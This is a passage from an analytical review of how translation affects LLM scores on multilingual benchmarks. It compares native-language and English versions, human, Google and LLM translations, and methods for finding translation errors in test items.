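Kang and Kim conclude that models tie factual knowledge to the language in which they learned it. They didn't report checking the translations, so errors could account for some of the positive figures. The Arabic column is more informative because all four models were given the same English text. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini scored five or six points lower in English than in Arabic, while Llama and Mistral scored four or five points higher. Translation errors alone can't explain that pattern. Llama and Mistral were probably weaker in Arabic, so the benefit of working in English outweighed any loss from translation.

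Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to remove the effect of language skill. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages on two kinds of multiple-choice question. The culture-specific ones came from native benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English, and native speakers discarded the poor translations. The culture-neutral ones came from Global MMLU, which had translated them from English. For each kind of question, Zhang and colleagues estimated a model's ability in the local language and in English, using the same type of psychometric model that Dhar and colleagues fitted to MGSM. They then calculated

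- LocalGap = local-language ability − English ability, on culture-specific questions;
- GlobalGap = local-language ability − English ability, on culture-neutral questions;
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap.

LocalGap is the mother tongue effect on a different scale. GlobalGap is meant to capture language skill alone, so subtracting it from LocalGap should leave the advantage of recalling local knowledge in the local language, called KnowledgeGap. For Telugu and Nepali, the average LocalGap was −0.27 and the average GlobalGap was −1.22, which gives a KnowledgeGap of +0.95. A gap of −1.22 would lower a 50% chance of answering correctly in English to 23% in the local language.

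KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language pairs, including many in which the model scored higher in English. Zhang and colleagues infer that models often have local knowledge but are too weak in the local language to show it.

The method assumes that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty. The culture-neutral questions were translated from English, and the culture-specific ones into English. An error in a Telugu version of a culture-neutral question makes GlobalGap more negative, while an error in an English version of a culture-specific question makes LocalGap more positive. Both errors increase KnowledgeGap. If translation shifted each gap by 0.3, it would account for 0.6 of the 0.95 KnowledgeGap found for Telugu and Nepali. KnowledgeGap would also rise if models had memorised English MMLU questions. The native speakers' checks should have limited errors in the English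 versions, but Dhar and colleagues' results for Global MMLU cast doubt on the assumption of equal difficulty. KnowledgeGap is therefore probably too high, though it's hard to say by how much.

The results for the strongest models don't depend on that subtraction. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a positive LocalGap in most languages, so they usually did better on culture-specific questions in the original language than in English. That agrees with the *MultiLoKo* results for the best models of 2024. Averaged over all the models, LocalGap was clearly positive only for Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42).

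### Hard reasoning questions

By contrast, all 14 models tested in *MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025) did better in English than in the original languages. Native speakers wrote the benchmark's 1,055 reasoning questions in French, Spanish and Chinese, and the researchers produced English versions of the 580 that involve cultural knowledge or maths. On those 580 questions, the average mother tongue effect (the original-language score minus the English score) was −5.4 points.

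The difference came mostly from maths, where models scored on average 19.1 points lower in Spanish than in English, 12.5 lower in Chinese and 1.0 lower in French. On cultural questions, they did 5.0 points better in French than in English and slightly worse in Spanish and Chinese. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that models retrieve the facts needed for the maths questions more reliably in English.

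The difference could also arise because the questions were selected to be hard in the original language. Fabbri and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five models failed it. As in Lin and colleagues' rewriting test, a second attempt could then raise scores by chance alone. If chance were the main cause, the five models used for selection should show a larger effect than the other nine, but the averages are similar, at −5.2 and −5.4. Selection may still matter, since the other nine include close relatives of the five and may have had trouble with the same wording.

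Translation may also have removed part of the task. One Spanish maths question gives the price of a fridge in Tijuana as "20 milagritos", slang that the solver has to understand as 20,000 pesos. A translator who writes "20,000 pesos" removes that step. Fabbri and colleagues told their translators to carry over the logic of each question and to preserve its cultural character where they could, which is sensible but leaves a lot to the translator's judgment. The large effect for Spanish maths could partly reflect slang that was translated into plain English.

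The remaining 475 questions have no English version. They involve wordplay or grammar, such as a French riddle in which "mon chien Michel" (my dog Michel) sounds like "Mont Saint-Michel". An English score for the benchmark therefore leaves out the questions that depend most on knowing the original language. Other benchmarks can lose such questions less visibly if translators or reviewers drop items that don't work in English, as Zhang and colleagues' reviewers did when a translation was poor.

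### Exams translated into English

Technical and medical exams depend less on local culture, so they better show how translation affects ordinary academic questions. Three sets of exam results compare the same questions in the original language and in English, though their translation methods differ considerably.

*Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (Grzybowski, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2024) used Poland's final exams for medical and dental graduates. Experts at the national examination centre translate these exams into English for foreign candidates. The comparison below covers 13 sittings of the medical exam, each with about 200 questions.

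Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, tested four models on 433 questions in electrical and computer engineering. One researcher translated the questions from Persian and the other checked the translations. The formulas were identical in both versions.

In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) used 172 rheumatology questions from Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to check machine translations of the questions against the Spanish.

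| Exam | Model | Original language | English | Mother tongue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish medical exam | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.3% | 64.7% | −13.4 |
| | Bielik 11B | 62.4% | 57.0% | +5.4 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 80.9% | 82.6% | −1.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 88.7% | +1.3 |
| Iranian engineering exams | Grok 4 | 70.4% | 73.0% | −2.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 71.1% | +0.2 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 78.5% | −0.2 |
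| | GPT-5 | 79.2% | 80.6% | −1.4 |
| Spanish rheumatology questions | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 68.0% | −4.1 |
| | Gemma 4 12B | 80.8% | 82.6% | −1.7 |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.0 |

The weaker general-purpose models usually did better in English, and the stronger ones scored about the same in both languages. The Polish results are the clearest because the set is large and the translations are good. Llama 3.1 8B passed one of the 13 exams in Polish and all 13 in English. That difference mostly reflects its poor Polish, since Llama 3.1 70B gained less than two points from the same translations. Bielik, a model tuned for Polish, scored lower in English than in Polish. As a result, Llama 3.1 8B ranks above Bielik on the English version but below it on the Polish one.

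For strong models, these results suggest that a careful translation of a technical exam gives roughly the same average score as the original. For three of the four models on the Iranian exams, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad ruled out a difference of more than five points in either direction, but not a smaller one. For Grok 4, they couldn't rule out an English advantage of up to six points.

A model can score about the same on both versions while getting different questions right. Depending on the model, between 13.6% and 19.6% of the Iranian questions were answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in the other. On *MultiLoKo*'s measure of consistency, that is 0.76 to 0.84, far above the highest value reported in that paper, 0.46. But the Iranian exams have four options and the models got most of the questions right, which left less room for their answers to differ between languages.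 Each model also answered each version only once. Some answers would probably have changed if the model had seen the same Persian question twice, so without repeated runs it is unclear how many of the differences came from the language.

If translation had made particular questions much easier or harder, several models should have changed in the same direction on them. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad found only five questions on which at least three models did so, and roughly two would be expected if the models' changes were unrelated. This is little sign of serious damage to individual questions, although four models are too few to detect smaller shifts in difficulty. The models could also have searched the web, because the researchers used a commercial search interface and didn't explicitly turn retrieval off. A model that found the source exam online could have given the same answer in either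 language.

The Spanish results include the most recent models but add only limited evidence. GPT-6 Sol got 171 of the 172 questions right in each language, so even a translation that made many questions somewhat harder might not have lowered its score. The other models had more room to differ, and Madrid-García and colleagues found no statistically detectable language difference for the ones they tested, but the intervals are wide. For Qwen3-8B, the interval runs from a 10.5-point advantage in English to a 2.3-point advantage in Spanish.

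Most of these exams have been public for some time, so equal scores could also reflect memorised answers, which Yao and colleagues showed can carry over between languages.

### Original English against translated English

A researcher needs two English versions of the same question to find out whether translated English itself is harder for models. Researchers usually create the second version by back-translation, which means translating an English question into another language and then back into English.

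Lin and colleagues had DeepSeek's chat model translate the Chinese versions of their 228 MMMLU items and of 100 Belebele items back into English. They removed items whose new wording overlapped too little with the original, which left 213 MMMLU items and 87 Belebele items. Three OpenAI models then answered both English versions. The table gives each model's accuracy on the items for which it gave a readable answer both times.

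| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, through Chinese | Belebele, original | Belebele, through Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 78.9% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.6% | 74.2% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87.6% | 82.8% | 97.6% | 96.3% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 percentage points across items and models, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 4.4 points. For the two models other than GPT-5.4-mini, the fall was 1.5 points and the interval includes zero (−0.8 to 3.9). GPT-5.4-mini gave no readable answer to more than a tenth of the questions in each English version, apparently because it reached its output limit while reasoning. The interval also includes zero when only the MMLU items are counted.

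Even if the loss is real, its cause is unclear. Lin and colleagues were looking for English cues that survive in the Chinese version and disappear in the translation back into English, but they point out that new errors and awkward English would lower the score too. A model that has memorized the exact wording of the original MMLU questions would also lose some of that advantage when the wording changes.

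The 2.2-point drop from back-translation isn't a safe estimate of how much translating a Spanish or Japanese question into English lowers scores. Back-translation involves two translations, so it has more chances to introduce errors, which could make the figure too high. Other differences could make it too low. The content was originally in English, so every concept in it already has an English name, and Zhang and Toral found that text that is already a translation tends to be easier to translate. Lin and colleagues' filter also removed the translations that differed most from the original, which would have hidden some of the worst errors.

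A second back-translation test provides little evidence about the effect of wording. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) used versions of a 30-question physics test in 53 languages, along with English back-translations of those versions. GPT-4o correctly answered 97% to 100% of the questions that it could solve without a picture, so wording could hardly affect the score. It correctly answered fewer than 40% of the questions that needed a picture, but mainly because it had difficulty reading the images.

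The direct evidence on translated English covers one language pair, about 300 questions and three models from one company. It makes a very large average loss in score unlikely for those questions and models, but it can't show whether the loss is two points or none.

### English questions against different translated questions

Evaluators may also want to compare a model's scores on a translated exam and on one written in English, for example to test whether it is better at American medicine than Spanish medicine. The two exams contain different questions, and that difference can easily affect scores more than translation does.

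Madrid-García and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol on Spanish exam questions translated into English and on a separate set of 52 English case descriptions, mostly from published reports of rare or easily confused diseases. The model scored 99.4% on the exam questions and 76.9% on the case descriptions. The study didn't use this comparison to measure the effect of translation, and the 22.5-point difference shouldn't be attributed to translation, because the case descriptions require choosing a diagnosis from as many as 18 candidates, while the exam questions have four or five options.

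The same mistake is harder to notice when both sets have the same name. Grzybowski and colleagues had 22 sittings of the Polish medical exam but only 14 in English, and they warn against comparing the two totals. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, scored 55.2% on all the Polish sittings and 66.1% on all the English ones, a difference of 10.9 points. On the 13 sittings available in both languages, the difference was 4.6 points, so more than half of the apparent advantage of English came from comparing different exams. For most of the other models, the two methods gave similar results, so an evaluator who checked only one of those models might have missed the problem.

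No study seems to have matched questions written in English with different questions translated into English, on both topic and difficulty, and then compared models' scores. Matching on topic is feasible, since medical and engineering syllabuses overlap between countries. Matching on difficulty is harder, because exam results from different countries come from different candidates. Researchers could give both sets to the same bilingual candidates, with the translated questions in their original language, and use the results to choose questions of similar difficulty. Even then, questions that people find equally hard in Spanish and English might not be equally hard for a model.

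## Does it matter whether a person or a machine did the translating?

Several studies have given models the same questions in human and machine translation, and their results conflict. In *MultiLoKo*, every model scored lower on average when Google Translate had translated the questions. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced human translations with an LLM's, and average scores rose in every language they tested. Sapenov and Savelka (2026), in *mmPISA-bench*, found hardly any difference. The three studies used different translation systems, kinds of question and human translations, so all three results could be correct.

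### Google Translate against human translators

For each model and language, *MultiLoKo* subtracts the score on Google's translation from the score on a human translation of the same questions. The table gives the results for five of the eleven models, in percentage points.

| Model | Average loss with machine translation | Largest loss in one language | Largest gain in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
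| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.8 | 18.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 | 21.6 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4 | 21.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Chat | 3.1 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.8 | 20.8 | 9.6 |

All eleven models scored lower on average on the machine translations, with losses ranging from 0.4 points for the weakest model to 5.8 points. These losses were roughly a tenth to a quarter of the models' scores on the human translations.

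The paper doesn't say which direction of translation these figures cover, but Claude's results make it fairly clear. Because of its formatting problem, Claude scored about 5% or less on questions in English, translated or not, so it could hardly have lost 20.8 points on them. The figures must therefore come from the English questions and their translations into the other 30 languages, and they don't show how well machine translation into English works.

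The ranking of models barely changed between the human translations and Google's. The rank correlation was 0.97, and the only changes were three swaps between neighbouring models whose scores were too close to separate statistically. The ranking of languages changed more, with a correlation of 0.88. Russian, Swedish and Urdu had higher average scores with Google's translations than with the human ones.

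The results for single languages call for some caution because each is based on 250 questions, and the table shows the most extreme of 30 results. A five-point gain could easily be due to chance, but a 20-point loss is too large for that. No language's score shifted by more than about 12 points when averaged over the models, so the largest losses were probably in different languages for different models.

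The developers think the main cause is the quality of Google's translations, which may have made some questions unanswerable. They didn't count the errors. Errors probably lowered scores more because an answer has to match a reference answer exactly. Google's system translated one sentence at a time, so if it also translated the reference answers, it probably translated each one without its question. Suppose the answer to a question about a Steven Spielberg film is *Jaws*. The German title is *Der weiße Hai* (the white shark), but a system given only the word "Jaws" might write *Kiefer*, the body part. A model that gave the real German title would then get no credit.

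### An LLM against human translators

Du and colleagues tested decision models, language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each answer in a fixed set. For example, software uses those probabilities to route a request or block a harmful one. The 25 models have between 26 and 57 billion parameters, and all derive from Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

The 25 models answered 100 Belebele items in 13 languages and 100 XNLI items in ten. Each item appeared in English, in the benchmark's own human translation and in a new translation by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the models' average accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals for some languages.

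| Items | English | Human translation | LLM translation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, all 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% | +3.6 |
| German | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.0% | +0.1 (−1.0 to +1.2) |
| Hindi | 98.8% | 90.2% | 97.6% | +7.4 (+3.5 to +11.8) |
| Tamil | 98.8% | 83.5% | 92.6% | +9.0 (+4.8 to +13.7) |
| XNLI, all ten languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% | +5.9 |
| German | 91.2% | 87.8% | 88.2% | +0.4 (−3.4 to +4.3) |
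| Swahili | 91.2% | 80.0% | 84.4% | +4.4 (−2.1 to +10.4) |
| Vietnamese | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% | +9.4 (+3.2 to +15.6) |

Scores were higher on the LLM translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On XNLI, the same models scored 10.0 points below their English score with the human translations and 4.1 points below it with the LLM translations. On Belebele, the gap shrank from 4.7 points to 1.1.

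The count of 23 out of 23 is weaker evidence than it seems because the results aren't independent. Every language used the same English items, the same models and the same translator. A few English items that are hard for people to translate well could lower scores on the human translations in many languages at once. There are also few items, so a four-point difference in one language is only about four questions. Still, chance is a poor explanation for differences of seven to ten points in Tamil, Hindi, Thai, Arabic and Vietnamese.

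Du and colleagues conclude that LLM-translated tests make the language gap look too small. They find the same tendency across their full set of benchmarks, though there they can't separate it from differences in task and language. Their conclusion depends on human translations giving the right gap. If the human versions contain mistakes, they make the gap look too large, and the true figure could be nearer to the LLM's. The experiment doesn't show which is the case, because no native speaker checked GPT-6 Astra's translations and nobody compared the number of errors in the two versions.

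### PISA questions in 43 languages

Sapenov and Savelka used 25 multiple-choice questions, 14 in reading and 11 in maths, from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. All have official translations in 43 languages, and Sapenov and Savelka made a second version of each with Google Translate. PISA has source versions in both English and French, so they translated the English version into French and the French version into English.

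OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude answered every version five times at each of five reasoning settings, from none to high effort. The Claude results combine Opus 4.5 with the smaller Haiku 4.5, which was used where reasoning couldn't be turned off in Opus. Claude's accuracy was 92.3% on the official translations and 92.8% on Google's. GPT-5.1's was 89.5% and 90.1%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and setting, accuracy was 0.2 to 1.3 points higher on the machine translation, and the tenth was a tie.

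The experiment produced 107,500 answers, but from only 25 questions. Asking each question five times measures how consistently a model answers it, but doesn't show whether the results would hold for other questions. Most of the questions were also too easy to show much harm from translation. Claude got more than 99% of the 16 easier ones right in either version. On the nine hardest, it scored 80.0% on the official translations and 80.5% on Google's, while GPT scored 75.6% and 76.7%, respectively. Sapenov and Savelka conclude that good machine translation may often be adequate for testing reasoning. That's reasonable for questions like these, but nine hard questions are too few to rule out a loss of several points on a larger test.

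The human translations in this comparison are unusually strong, because PISA's translations go through adaptation, validation and reconciliation between versions. They also include some localisation. For example, in the Kazakh version of a reading question about giving aspirin to a chicken, the people on the internet forum have names such as Möldir and Nurgül. The official wording has also been online for some time, so a model that had memorised it would have an advantage on the human version. Even so, the human translations showed no visible lead over the machine translations.

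### Newer machine translations against older ones

Machine translation keeps changing, so a result for one system can't be assumed to hold for all of them. Yukhymenko and colleagues at the Bulgarian institute INSAIT compared the output of their LLM translation pipeline with existing translations of four benchmarks, but most of those translations were also done by machine.

In their most elaborate method, a model first writes several translations of a whole item, including its options. The model then ranks these candidates in several rounds. Each candidate appears once in every position, because LLM judges are sensitive to order. Finally, the model rereads all the candidates and corrects the winner. With five candidates, this takes 11 model calls per item.

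Four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters generally did better on the new translations. Besides the gain of 3.4 points on Winogrande, their average scores rose by 2.35 points on ARC-Challenge (school science questions), 1.63 on HellaSwag and 0.94 on MMLU. The MMLU gain was small even though Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the new Ukrainian translation better than the one in Global MMLU for 8,750 of 14,042 items and worse for only 2,016. The Global MMLU version came from Google Translate, and people had corrected only about a fifth of it. An LLM judge may be biased towards an LLM translator's wording, but even a real improvement in most items might barely change the score if the older wording was clumsy but understandable.

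The one exception involving human translation was Bulgarian Winogrande. Models scored higher on the version from an older set of benchmarks, which Yukhymenko and colleagues had made with professional translators, than on the pipeline's version. They take this as a sign that some languages and benchmarks still need people. But grammatical hints can also raise Winogrande scores, so the professional version isn't necessarily the better test.

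Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) made the widest use of machine translation in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*. They translated test sets for four tasks into 198 languages with a single system and examined where the resulting scores were reliable or misleading. They conclude that machine translation isn't yet fully reliable for evaluation, but that ignoring it would make it impossible to follow progress in languages with no other tests.

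Rajaee and colleagues also found that existing benchmarks overstate how well models handle low-resource languages (those with little training text) because of the languages chosen for the benchmarks. This is plausible, since developers tend to start with languages where they can find translators and data. But translation systems also tend to be worse in languages with little data, so some of the low scores in the added languages may come from poor translations. Checking this would require human translations, which mostly don't exist.

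Human translations can still be better than an LLM's, as they were for Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. For *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), reviewers rated human and LLM translations of 100 medical documents on a five-point scale. The human translations averaged 4.53 for medical accuracy and 4.33 for fluency, compared with 4.18 and 3.86 for the LLM's. These ratings measure the quality of the texts rather than models' scores on a test, but they are a reason not to extend Du and colleagues' result to languages that LLMs handle much less well than Tamil or Swahili.

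### Why the studies disagree

The table sets the three direct comparisons side by side. A negative number means that models did worse on the machine translation.

| Study | Machine translator | Questions | Machine score minus human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MultiLoKo* | Google Translate | Short written answers about local facts | −0.4 to −5.8, by model |
| Sapenov and Savelka | Google Translate | Multiple choice, reading and maths | +0.5 (Claude), +0.6 (GPT) |
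| Du and colleagues, Belebele | GPT-6 Astra | Multiple choice about a passage | +3.6 |
| Du and colleagues, XNLI | GPT-6 Astra | How two sentences relate | +5.9 |

The first two studies both used Google Translate, so the choice of translation service can't explain why they disagree. The type of question probably matters more. A PISA reading passage contains many clues to what an awkward word means, and the model only has to pick the right option. A *MultiLoKo* question is short, often depends on a name and requires one exact answer. The models also differ. Those in *MultiLoKo* date from 2024, and later ones may handle faulty wording better.

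It's harder to say why machine translation made no difference on PISA but raised scores on Belebele and XNLI. The translator may matter, since GPT-6 Astra is a newer kind than Google Translate, but so may the quality of the human translations. If PISA's human translations are better than those in Belebele and XNLI, machine translation of the same quality on all three could match PISA's and be better than the others.

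### Why an LLM's translation might be easier

One possible reason is that the human translations contain errors. Belebele's Khmer question with the insect answers suggests that serious errors can go uncorrected. The differences between languages also fit this explanation. GPT-6 Astra's advantage is close to zero in German and Spanish, for which good translators are easy to find, and largest on Belebele in Tamil, Hindi and Thai.

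The models' confidence is weaker evidence of errors in the human version. A model that correctly understands a mistranslated question may be sure of an answer that the answer key marks as wrong. On the human version of XNLI in Vietnamese, the models' average confidence was 8.2 points higher than their accuracy, compared with 2.4 points on the LLM version. Translation errors would produce this larger gap. But Du and colleagues found that confidence generally falls less than accuracy outside English, so a model that simply struggled with the Vietnamese might show the same gap.

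For XNLI, another possible cause is the loss of words shared by the premise and hypothesis, which Artetxe and colleagues attributed to translating the two separately. GPT-6 Astra translated them together, with instructions to keep names and terms consistent, which would restore many of the shared words. Separate translation seems the most likely cause of at least part of the 5.9-point difference, because the evidence for it comes from outside the new experiment.

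Belebele could have the same problem to a lesser extent. Its passages come from FLORES, a set of human translations, so the people who translated the questions had to match wording that other translators had already chosen.

An LLM's translation may also be better in ways that go beyond avoiding errors. GPT-6 Astra was given the whole item without the answer key, but it could probably answer most of the questions itself. If an English word had two possible translations, it could therefore choose the one that fit the correct option. As *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, a translation can even correct a fault in the English item. Some of these changes make a question clearer, but others could give away the answer, as the verb ending did in the Ukrainian Winogrande.

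Du and colleagues suggest that LLM translations are easier for models because they stay closer to the English source than human translations do. They didn't measure how close either version was to English, and they had prompted the LLM to write in the natural style of an educated native speaker. Lin and colleagues' rewriting test offers little support for the idea. When DeepSeek rewrote translated Chinese questions in more natural Chinese, which presumably moved them away from English, the models' scores did not appear to fall.

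That test fits better with the remaining explanation, that LLMs do better on text written by other LLMs. The wording may be more predictable to them, or they may have trained on a lot of similar text. In the study of questions about pictures, a model did better on machine-translated questions after training on such questions. The XNLI results in German and Spanish are some evidence against a general advantage. In both languages, scores on the human version left room for improvement, but scores on the machine version were higher by half a point or less. However, the intervals allow for gains of four or five points, and models that read German well may not need easier wording.

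These explanations are compatible. Much of the difference on XNLI probably comes from translating the sentences separately, and much of the difference on Belebele probably comes from errors or clumsy wording in the human translations. The case that closeness to English explains the difference is weaker, and a preference for LLM wording is plausible but almost untested.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

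An easy first step would be to have bilingual readers examine the items that most models got wrong in the human translation but right in the LLM's. For Belebele in Tamil, that might be about ten questions. The readers should also check a random sample of the other items, to see whether errors are rarer where scores didn't change.

But finding errors wouldn't show how much they lower scores. Measuring that requires new versions of the same items, each differing from another in one respect.

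| Possible cause | Versions to compare | Result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the human translation | The existing version, and the same version after editors correct only its meaning | The corrected version scores higher |
| Parts translated separately | LLM translations of whole items, and of each part in a separate call | The whole-item version scores higher |
| Wording closer to English | A literal and a free translation by the same LLM | The literal version scores higher |
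| Wording that suits models | An LLM translation, and a person's rewording of it that is equally close to English | The LLM's wording scores higher |

For the last two comparisons, bilingual reviewers would first have to confirm that both versions mean the same thing, without knowing which was which. They should also check for wording that gives away the answer. The experiment would need more than one LLM translator, since Du and colleagues used only GPT-6 Astra, and including Google Translate would allow comparison with the results of *MultiLoKo* and the PISA questions. It would also need more items. Using all 900 Belebele questions instead of 100 would make the confidence intervals about a third as wide, narrow enough to detect most differences of two or three points.

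Native speakers could answer the questions too, with each person seeing only one version of each item. If they also did better on the LLM's translation, that translation would probably be clearer or give away the answer to people as well as models. If only the models did better, the cause would more likely be wording that suits models or traces of English that help them.

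## How much of the gap between languages comes from translation errors?

On the original version of MGSM, GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the maths problems in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of −17.6 points. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, researchers at Google corrected the questions and the script that reads the models' answers, and the gap shrank to −1.2 points, or three problems out of 250. Faults in a test can therefore create almost all of a large gap, but this is an extreme case, and more than half of the improvement came from correcting the script rather than the questions. To estimate how much translation errors contribute more generally, researchers have to find the errors and then work out how much they change the scores.

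### How researchers find errors

The most careful method is to have professional translators mark every incorrect stretch of text (an "error span") in each item and record the type and severity of the error. For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, professional linguists marked 225 items from EU20, a set of five benchmarks that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. Nine linguists, one per language, each marked 25 items and found about six errors per item.

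Expert marking is slow, and using one linguist per language leaves no way to measure how far a second would have agreed. It also doesn't show whether an error affects the answer. In one Romanian maths problem, DeepL changed the prices of almonds and walnuts from per pound to per kilogram. A linguist should mark that as an error, but the answer may stay the same if the unit changes throughout the problem.

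COMET, a family of neural models, is much cheaper. It compares a translation with its source and predicts how people would rate its quality, usually as a score from 0 to 1. A recent version, xCOMET-XXL, also marks error spans. A language model can instead judge the translation and list the errors it finds. The table compares these methods with the linguists on the 225 items. An automatic span matched a linguist's span if the two overlapped by at least 80% of the shorter one.

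| Who or what marked the errors | Errors marked per item | Share of the linguists' errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Linguists | 6.1 | not applicable |
| xCOMET-XXL | 7.0 | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.2 | 44% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7 | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4 | 9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.3 | 8% |

Even GPT-5.2 found fewer than half of the errors the linguists marked. xCOMET-XXL marked more text than the linguists, but mostly in different places. Some of the disagreement is only about where an error begins and ends, but the five automatic methods also agreed little more than chance would predict on which items contained any error.

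COMET scores are also an imperfect measure of translation quality. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) found that longer EU20 translations tended to get lower scores, so a benchmark's average partly reflects the length of its items. On MMLU, DeepL's raw translations had a higher median xCOMET-XXL score than Global MMLU's human-edited ones in all five languages compared. DeepL's translations may be better, or the metric may give higher scores to their style.

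A translation-quality score may also mean different things in different languages. *IndicDBBench* (Dawar, Karanth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on turning questions into database queries, and used COMET to decide which translated questions native speakers should review. COMET flagged 26.0% of the Marathi translations, but only 1.5% to 6.2% in the other four Indian languages. Dawar and colleagues attributed this to how COMET scores Marathi, not to worse translations. The reviewers rejected a Marathi question in which maize had become sorghum and a Bengali one in which "descending" had become "ascending". Each error changes only one word, but either would produce the wrong query.

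With all of these methods, a fault in the English source can be counted as a translation error. One English ARC question mentions "terrestrial plants" where its author evidently meant "planets", and DeepL accurately translated this as *terrestrische Pflanzen*. In the EU20 sample, an average of 8% of the spans that the linguists marked as errors, and 14% of those that Mistral Large marked, overlapped with text that GPT-5.2 had traced to a fault in the English.

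### Items that no longer match their source

A program can catch some faults without understanding the text. Thellmann and colleagues checked whether each EU20 item had the same correct option number as the English, had no empty fields, belonged to the right part of the benchmark, and existed in all 20 languages. The option numbers always matched, but the other checks turned up several problems:

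- Of HellaSwag's 10,042 English items, 327 (3.3%) had empty answer options in at least one translation. DeepL seems to have had trouble with endings that were only sentence fragments.
- German was missing 63 HellaSwag items, and Spanish, French and Italian were missing four each.
- ARC has an easy set and a hard set. In English, the worked examples shown to a model came from the same set as the test question, while the translated versions mixed the two.

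English and translated scores could differ for reasons unrelated to the wording. In tests of AI agents, developers also have to check that certain text was left unchanged. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a test of tool-using agents for Southeast Asian languages, treats a corrupted user ID such as "raj_sanchez_7340" as a major error because the agent's software needs the exact string. It also counts changing "gift card" to "credit card" as a major error because this can lead the agent to take the wrong action.

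These programs can't easily detect a misaligned item, where two languages have different questions under the same number. This could happen if, for example, item 40 is missing from the German file and a researcher pairs the files by row. German item 41 would then be paired with English item 40, and every later pair would be wrong too. Pairing by a permanent identifier prevents this, but only if the identifier is attached to the right text. A matching option number doesn't guarantee that it is, because the number may have been copied from the English file along with the identifier.

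Lin and colleagues found two history questions unrelated to their English originals among 228 Chinese MMMLU items. This 0.9% is the closest thing to a published rate of such misalignment. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they give a sense of scale. If the answer key still belongs to the English question, a model that would normally get 80% of four-option items right would get about 25% of the misaligned ones right by chance. At a rate of 0.9%, its overall score would fall by about half a point. Misalignment is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between languages, but it can ruin a comparison of individual items. A developer can find misaligned items by translating each one back into the source language and looking for pairs with little in common.

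### How many items are faulty

Estimates of the error rate depend heavily on the judge. Thellmann and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large check EU20 and counted an item as clean if at least two of them found no error. By that standard, the share of clean items was 72.6% for ARC, 66.3% for MMLU, 65.2% for TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods), 56.7% for GSM8K and 19.3% for HellaSwag. In Latvian, 74.4% of HellaSwag items had an error of meaning. Results varied more between benchmarks than between languages.

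But these three judges missed the most errors in the comparison with linguists, so the true share of error-free items is probably lower. In a smaller sample from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, 63% of the models' answers were to questions whose translations had at least one error, according to GPT-5.2.

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) audited Icelandic benchmarks. Three of them, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, labelled samples from 12 benchmarks as valid, flawed or severely flawed. They found no severely flawed items in Winogrande, which people had translated and localised. In machine-translated HellaSwag, none of the three labelled any of the 250 items they checked as valid. Fewer than 10% of the MMLU items they checked were valid, though that sample had only 28 items.

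Two Icelandic leaderboards use different versions of ARC, both translated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the version on the EuroEval leaderboard, 20% of the sampled items were valid and 37% were severely flawed. One published question consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. In the version used by Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, 55% were valid and 7% were severely flawed. Some of the flaws in Miðeind's version arose because the model localised people's names. For example, it changed Louis Pasteur to Louis Guðmundsson in a question about Pasteur's method for reducing bacteria in milk.

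Human translation wasn't always reliable either. In one Icelandic Belebele item, the correct answer is the country Turkey, but the option reads *kalkúnn*, the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation, although Belebele's developers say the translators didn't.

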